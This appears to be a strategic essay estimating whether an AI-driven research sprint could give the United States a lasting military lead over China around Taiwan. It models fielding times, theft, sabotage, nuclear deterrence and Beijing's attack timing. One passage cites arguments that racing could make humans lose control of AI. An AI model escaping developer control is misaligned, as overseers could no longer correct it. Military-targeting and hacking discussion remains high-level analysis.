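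A growing gap might not show up in public tests at first. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if the data include models it hasn't released. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Even forecasters who expect extremely fast progress doubt that the United States would keep it to itself. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

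### A seven-month lead and a tenfold speed-up

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times as fast for six months, while China's pace stays the same. Measured at the old pace, the United States would make 60 months of progress in that time and China would make six, so the American lead would grow from seven months to 61, or about five years. At Aschenbrenner's rate, American algorithms would become about 300 times as efficient.

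In month 7, China reaches the level at which the American sprint began. If its research then speeds up just as much, it finishes its own sprint in month 13, seven months after the United States. The American lead in capability is enormous for a while, but China is still only seven months behind, as it was before the sprint. Even if neither country ever slowed down again, the United States would be ahead by 70 months of progress at the ordinary pace, which China would cover in seven calendar months.

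Suppose AI designs a new weapon at the end of the American sprint, and either country needs 18 months to produce it in quantity. US forces would have it in month 24. The table shows how long the PLA would take to get an equivalent weapon.

| What happens in China | Month it can design the weapon | Month the PLA has it in quantity | US fielded lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research never speeds up | 67 | 85 | 61 |
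| Research speeds up threefold from month 7 | 27 | 45 | 21 |
| Research speeds up tenfold from month 7 | 13 | 31 | 7 |
| Spies steal the design in month 8 | 8 | 26 | 2 |

If both countries speed up equally, the fielded lead is seven months, the same as without a sprint. China could eliminate that lead by producing in 11 months what takes the United States 18 months.

The second row may be the most realistic if China can't steal the results, mainly because of chips. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it would speed up less if a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how fast AI can do research. Aschenbrenner says the strongest objection he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute surprisingly little to progress at the leading laboratories. One plausible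 explanation is that they lack chips, which supports the idea that computing power limits research. Such a limit would make a tenfold speed-up harder to reach, but also harder for China to repeat.

### Theft, sabotage and loss of control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could get far enough ahead, partly because its models could be stolen. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the best-resourced states. The paper considers it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months, so one that waited for the sprint to begin before improving its security would probably be too late. Thieves would still need the skill to use and improve a stolen model.

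China might also sabotage American data centres, with hackers or even missiles. In the worked example, if an attack stopped American research for two months, the United States would finish its sprint in month 8 and its calendar lead would fall from seven months to five. A two-month pause by American developers to check that their models were safe would have the same effect.

Those racing to build AI might have good reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress makes people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have an advantage to use. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or slow down because they think companies are not on track to make an automated researcher that reliably does what its developers intend. If these arguments are right, the United States can't safely develop AI as fast as possible and still trust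 its military to carry out orders.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that these objections aren't conclusive. AI could also help companies defend their networks, for example, and nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

### What would be ready in time

The sprint would help in the strait mainly through software, because US forces could install it before China finished its own sprint in month 13. The next table uses fielding times from earlier sections where available. The times for hacking tools and drone software are guesses.

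| Capability | Time needed after month 6 | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools, and repairs to US and Taiwanese networks | days or weeks | month 6 or 7 |
| Better models in targeting and planning software | 1 to 4.5 months | month 7 to mid-month 10 |
| New software for drones already in service | 3 to 6 months | month 9 to 12 |
| A simple new attack drone, in modest numbers | up to 12 months | by month 18 |
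| An advanced new drone or missile, in quantity | 18 months | month 24 |
| New submarines and crewed aircraft | many years | too late |

The PLA would also need time to install its own new models, so the American software advantage could last beyond month 13. But it could end sooner if the PLA found a way to counter it.

Hacking could benefit the most. Kimi K3 was only months behind in general ability when it failed every attempt at the most serious kind of browser attack. With a gap of 61 ordinary months, American hackers might be able to shut down ports, supply databases and command networks just as the fleet was loading. They would still need a way into those networks, and some of the most important ones may have no outside connection. The PLA could also go back to radios and paper for parts of the operation, though this would slow it somewhat.

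Targeting software would have less room to improve, but AI could also get more missiles through the ships' defences by planning better routes. In the earlier example of 100 transports, 200 missiles sink 50 with perfect targeting if half the missiles get through. If three quarters got through, they would sink 75, the same number as if 100 more missiles had been built and fired with half getting through. But the gain depends on whether existing missiles can follow the new routes, and the PLA would also be using AI to try to protect its ships.

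### Whether AI could speed up the factories

Better software would be less useful if military strength still depended mainly on large numbers of key weapons such as drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view to Ding and Dafoe. Robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI, which is a reason to doubt that it will soon transform weapons production.

The best reply is that AI would also transform manufacturing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, and an "industrial explosion" to follow. AI could help much sooner by redesigning a drone around parts American companies already make, writing the software that inspects it, or finding out why a production line keeps stopping. Better simulations could also replace some physical tests, though engineers would still want to fire a new missile before relying on it.

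But existing factories would have to make the first robots, and China has more factories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China makes ten times as many drones as the United States and that AI would let either country double its output every six months. A seven-month head start would multiply American output by 2.2, but catching up with China's starting output would take 20 months. If output doubled every two months, the same head start would multiply it by 11, and the United States would briefly be ahead. That would be extremely fast for anything with motors and batteries, especially since American drone makers buy many of those parts from China. Once China had the same AI, its larger industry would gain more from it.

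AI-accelerated manufacturing is therefore a good reason to expect American production to grow faster than it does now, but it gives little reason to expect a lead of a few months to overcome China's advantage in numbers.

### Nuclear retaliation

A decisive strategic advantage must hold even against nuclear-armed rivals, so it requires much more than a better air force or navy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be enough. A country might need to be 15 levels ahead of its rival, so a lead that looked huge in public tests could still be far too small.

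Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, the leap in military capability has to be extremely fast or sudden, because rivals could otherwise keep pace through their own projects or interfere before the leader finished. Second, the new AI has to undermine nuclear retaliation. They argue that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city, so China could still deter Washington with a few surviving weapons. If China had 300 warheads able to reach the United States and an American attack destroyed 99 percent of them, three would be left.

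A five-year gap in AI might satisfy the first condition. To satisfy the second, AI would have to help US forces find and destroy nearly every Chinese nuclear weapon, or intercept those that survived, and a president would have to trust it to work the first time. Much of that would require new sensors and interceptors, which would not be ready when the sprint ended. Even if the first four premises are true, the fifth is the weakest part of the argument.

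### How much less Taiwan requires

The example of the 100 transports roughly shows how much less it would take to stop an invasion. Suppose a landing fails if the defenders sink 60 of them. If the defenders have 400 missiles and better software cuts the share of other vessels it mistakes for transports from 10 percent to 2 percent, they would sink 84 transports instead of 51, and the landing would fail. This would require neither a new weapon nor superintelligent AI. With only 200 missiles, however, they would sink only 50 transports even with perfect targeting.

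The two aims also require different degrees of success. In these examples, US forces would have to destroy more than 99 percent of China's long-range nuclear weapons, many of which are hidden or well protected, but only 60 percent of a fleet of large, slow ships.

A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons would also be less believable if China risked losing only a landing force. A country facing a disarming attack may fire its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them anyway. After losing a landing force, China would still have its nuclear weapons and its government, so it would have much more to lose by starting a nuclear war. An AI advantage that worked without strikes on the Chinese mainland, for example by finding ships at sea, would be more useful than a larger one that depended on such strikes.

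A battle for the beaches might last only days, but US forces would need the advantage whenever the PLA chose to sail. In the worked example, better targeting software is in service by the middle of month 10 at the latest. If the PLA takes six months after month 13 to install an equal model, that advantage lasts until month 19. The new weapons don't arrive until month 24, so Taiwan would have neither advantage for about five months unless US forces kept their software ahead.

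## How Beijing's view of the lead's duration affects its timing

A US lead in AI could deter an attack on Taiwan if Beijing expects the lead to last. If Beijing expects the lead to end soon, it will probably wait. If the US doesn't have the lead yet but Beijing expects it to gain one, Beijing may attack first. The little public evidence on Chinese views suggests that Beijing expects the gap to close, which makes a panicked attack less likely but also makes the lead a weaker deterrent.

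### A rule for when to attack

Suppose Beijing attacks if

*pV* − *C* > *S*,

where *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *V* is the value Beijing puts on taking Taiwan, *C* is the cost of the war and *S* is the value of staying at peace. As an illustration, let *V* be 100, *C* 50 and *S* 10. Beijing then attacks if *p* is above 0.6. Nobody knows the real values, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

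Let *p* be 0.7 without an American lead. An attack is then worth 20 to Beijing, twice as much as peace. Suppose US forces deploy AI that cuts *p* to 0.5, so an attack is worth nothing. If Beijing thinks this advantage is permanent, it stays at peace.

If Beijing thinks the advantage will end in three years, it has a better option, which is to keep the peace until then and attack when *p* is back at 0.7. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, this plan is worth 18.6, more than either attacking now or never attacking. The lead has postponed the war without preventing it. In this model, a ten-year lead would also only postpone the war, unless something else changed in the meantime. (Over ten years something probably would, such as the leadership in Beijing or the strength of Taiwan's army.)

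In the third case, the advantage isn't in service yet, but Beijing expects it to cut *p* to 0.5 soon. An attack now is worth 20. The value of waiting depends on how long Beijing expects the advantage to last.

| Expected duration of the coming advantage | Value of waiting it out | Gain from attacking first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 years | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 16.0 | 4.0 |
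| For good | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The longer Beijing expects a US lead to last, the more the lead deters an attack once the US has the AI systems in service, but the more reason Beijing has to attack before then. Rushing an attack would also lower the PLA's chance of success. If that chance fell from 0.7 to 0.68, Beijing would do better to wait out a three-year lead. To forestall a permanent lead, it would attack at any chance of success above 0.6.

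At the example's *p* of 0.7, Beijing should attack even if no American lead is coming. It hasn't attacked, so its real estimate of *p* is probably lower. US intelligence agencies think Chinese officials already see a high risk that a landing would fail, especially if the United States intervened, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027* (2026).

A coming lead could still cause a war by making peace worth less to Beijing. Suppose *p* is 0.55, so an attack is worth 5, while peace is worth 10. Part of the value of peace is the hope of gaining Taiwan later. If the coming lead destroyed most of that hope and cut the value of peace, *S*, to 3, Beijing would attack now, even though its chance of success had not improved. Peter Harris calls this the "costs of restraint" in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*. He worries that Beijing could act because it expects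 Washington to recognise an independent Taiwan within five to ten years. He proposes that Washington make clear that peaceful unification remains possible in theory.

The other values and Beijing's view of whether the United States would fight at all matter as much as *p*. If Beijing valued Taiwan at 200, the threshold would fall to 0.3, so a lead that cut *p* to 0.5 would not change Beijing's decision.

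### Why a shift in power can cause a war

War is expensive, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why a coming shift in power can prevent such a deal. In the third case above, war is worth 20 to Beijing and peace 10, so Washington would have to offer concessions worth at least 10, perhaps limits on arms sales to Taiwan. But once Washington had deployed the advantage, it could withdraw the concessions without risking an attack. Beijing can foresee this, so it has little reason to trust the offer. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by Powell as the standard example of bargaining that collapses into conflict even though both states have complete information.

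*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND working paper, looks for the same danger in the race for AGI. According to RAND's list, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), the danger depends on what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect "rapid changes and durable first-mover advantages", which fits the table above. Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. As things stand, the United States would probably be the state with the monopoly.

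These findings are only partly reassuring for Taiwan. RAND's study is about attacks meant to change the AI race, and attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to do that because the United States would keep its far larger stock of chips. But Beijing also wants Taiwan for other reasons, so fear of American AI could matter just by changing the date of an attack Beijing was already considering.

Beijing may also be less afraid of an American lead than this reasoning assumes. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let the Americans go first, follow closely, and count on using the technology better. An attack would then be counterproductive, and Chinese leaders would rely on espionage instead. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built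 by a private company. Fearon argues in another chapter that even AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Chinese leaders agree with him, an American lead threatens their hopes for Taiwan but not the survival of their state, so they have less reason to risk an attack.

Washington could try to reassure Beijing, but Patell and Guest describe two problems with promises of restraint. A penalty that would hold the United States to its word today might seem trivial once the country is much more powerful. A new president may also have different intentions. Reassurance is easier if Beijing thinks it will catch up, because the promise then has to hold for only a few years. The most useful promise would probably be that Washington will use its lead to prevent a change in Taiwan's status by force and not to support formal independence.

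Beijing can attack before a US lead takes effect only if it sees the lead coming in time. Installing a better model in existing targeting software might take between one and four and a half months, which leaves little time to assemble an invasion fleet. A $54 billion drone programme, by contrast, gives years of warning. A software lead is therefore less likely to provoke an early attack, provided that US forces install the software before they talk about it.

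### Hiding a capability or revealing it

US forces do have to talk about the new software eventually, because Beijing would otherwise go on believing that *p* was 0.7. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but fails to announce it in time.

But once US forces reveal the software, *p* stays at 0.5 only until the PLA has a counter. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the opponent can counter it. AI software often meets the first condition. If US forces update their targeting software every few months, they can demonstrate last year's version and keep the current one secret. The second condition is harder to meet, because a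 decoy that fools the old version might also fool the current one.

Washington can deter Beijing without fully proving its claims. In the example, if Beijing puts the chance that the software works as claimed at *q*, its estimate of *p* is 0.7 − 0.2*q*. This falls to the threshold of 0.6 when *q* is 0.5, so Beijing holds back if it thinks the claim is at least as likely to be true as false.

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown how to disclose an advance without explaining it. On 5 December 2026, they jointly announced that unreleased models had helped each company find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The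 Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Such confirmation raises *q* without revealing the method.

But the PLA doesn't need the method to protect itself. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, so the PLA could switch to those. Both companies plan to switch in the first half of 2027. An armed force with thousands of old radios would probably take much longer, though some PLA systems may not use the affected algorithms at all. The announcement was presumably meant to get defenders to act, not to frighten Beijing. If it were used as a deterrent, it would have the drawback of prompting the opponent to start on a countermeasure.

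A state can use that reaction to its advantage. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can lead competitors to spend money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. If the PLA rebuilt its networks because of a vague American hint, it would have less money for landing craft.

Washington could also choose when to disclose a secret capability. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* uses formal models and historical cases to identify when a state might reveal one in a crisis. It might do so as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. If Washington waited until Chinese troops were boarding their ships, the PLA would have no time to develop a counter. But by then Chinese leaders might find it humiliating to back down, and might dismiss the revelation as a bluff.

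Experts disagree about whether leaving Beijing uncertain is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Fearon points out that commanders who can't tell whether an enemy has penetrated their networks will be less confident in any complex operation, which he calls a possible "mild force for peace". Both are probably right, because they are describing different kinds of uncertainty. Beijing is less likely to attack if it doubts that the PLA's radios will work on the day, but it could be more likely to attack if it is unsure what American AI will be able to do in two years.

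### What Beijing seems to believe

Chinese official media emphasise how quickly the gap is closing. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind, about one generation of models. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government-linked research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems.

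If Chinese leaders agree with Zhang, they have almost no reason to attack before an American advantage arrives, because they expect to match it within about three months. In the table, a three-month lead gives them a gain of only 0.1 from attacking first. They also have little reason to give up on force. But an article in an English-language official newspaper is weak evidence of what leaders believe. Beijing may want foreigners to think that American chip controls have failed, and its private estimate could be more pessimistic.

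Chinese military researchers might also overestimate how much of the American lead US forces can use. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study of how these researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The study found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way could count Claude as a US weapon even though the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 removing Claude from its systems. That would add to deterrence without any extra US effort, but every impressive commercial release could also look like a military threat.

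None of this shows whether anyone in Beijing connects American AI with an attack on Taiwan. The China Daily article doesn't mention Taiwan, and the PLA journals that RAND reviewed are mainly evidence of what the PLA wants from its own AI. Claims that the US lead is already deterring or provoking Beijing are therefore guesses.

### The calendar from 2027 to 2030

US officials believe Xi Jinping told the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. China has never confirmed this. In March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October that it still works towards 2027, but he treats the date as a deadline for his own forces and not as a forecast. US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade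 in 2027 and had no fixed timetable.

Officials have since become more confident that 2027 will pass without an invasion. They give two main reasons, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA's preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election, and some Chinese officials hope for a government more open to unification. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term in a row, particularly under President Lai Ching-te, Beijing may increasingly consider force, and one official expects a tense 2028 in that case.

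In the decision rule, the purges lower *p* for now and the election keeps *S* up. Both effects could fade in 2028, when the PLA might be readier and a victory for Lai would remove much of the hope that makes peace attractive to Beijing. That hope has some basis, since about 60 percent of Taiwanese voters chose other candidates in 2024 and Lai's party won because the opposition failed to unite.

Beijing also has to consider what the United States and its allies will have in service by about 2030. Jared McKinney told ChinaTalk that the American B-21 bomber, the Columbia-class submarine and Japan's new counter-strike forces should all arrive around then. He compares the situation with 1914, when German leaders feared that by 1917 Russia's army would have grown too large for them to win a two-front war. So Beijing may already face a version of the third case that is unrelated to AI. McKinney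 advises staggering new capabilities so that no long gap in deterrence opens up.

AI could help to fill that gap, but the timing is awkward. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could well attack for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously, but it relied partly on forecasts that put superhuman AI in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project now expects automated AI researchers in 2027, so an American sprint could begin just before Taiwan votes. If Lai won while Beijing was also expecting a large and lasting American advantage, *S* would fall just as *p* was about to, which is the most dangerous combination in the model.

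### How long the lead would have to last

These dates make a lead much more useful in some months than in others. A 12-month lead that entered service today would cover only a period in which Beijing seems unlikely to attack anyway. The lead needs to be in service by the beginning of 2028 and to last until the new bombers, submarines and missiles arrive. If they arrive in 2030, the lead needs to last two to three years. American weapons programmes often run late, so four or five years would be a safer assumption.

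Beijing would also have to expect the lead to last until the new weapons arrive. Suppose the lead ends in the middle of 2029 and the weapons arrive at the end of 2030. Beijing then has 18 months in which to attack, and it can prepare if it foresees the gap. More anti-ship missiles would help to end that period sooner. But President Trump has held up an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". The delay may make peace look slightly better to Beijing, but it leaves Taiwan weaker if deterrence fails.

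The PLA might counter any single version of the software sooner than that, so US forces would need a series of new versions, and Beijing would have to expect each one to be followed by another. A permanent four-month lead could therefore deter better than a 12-month lead that Beijing expects to eliminate by 2029.
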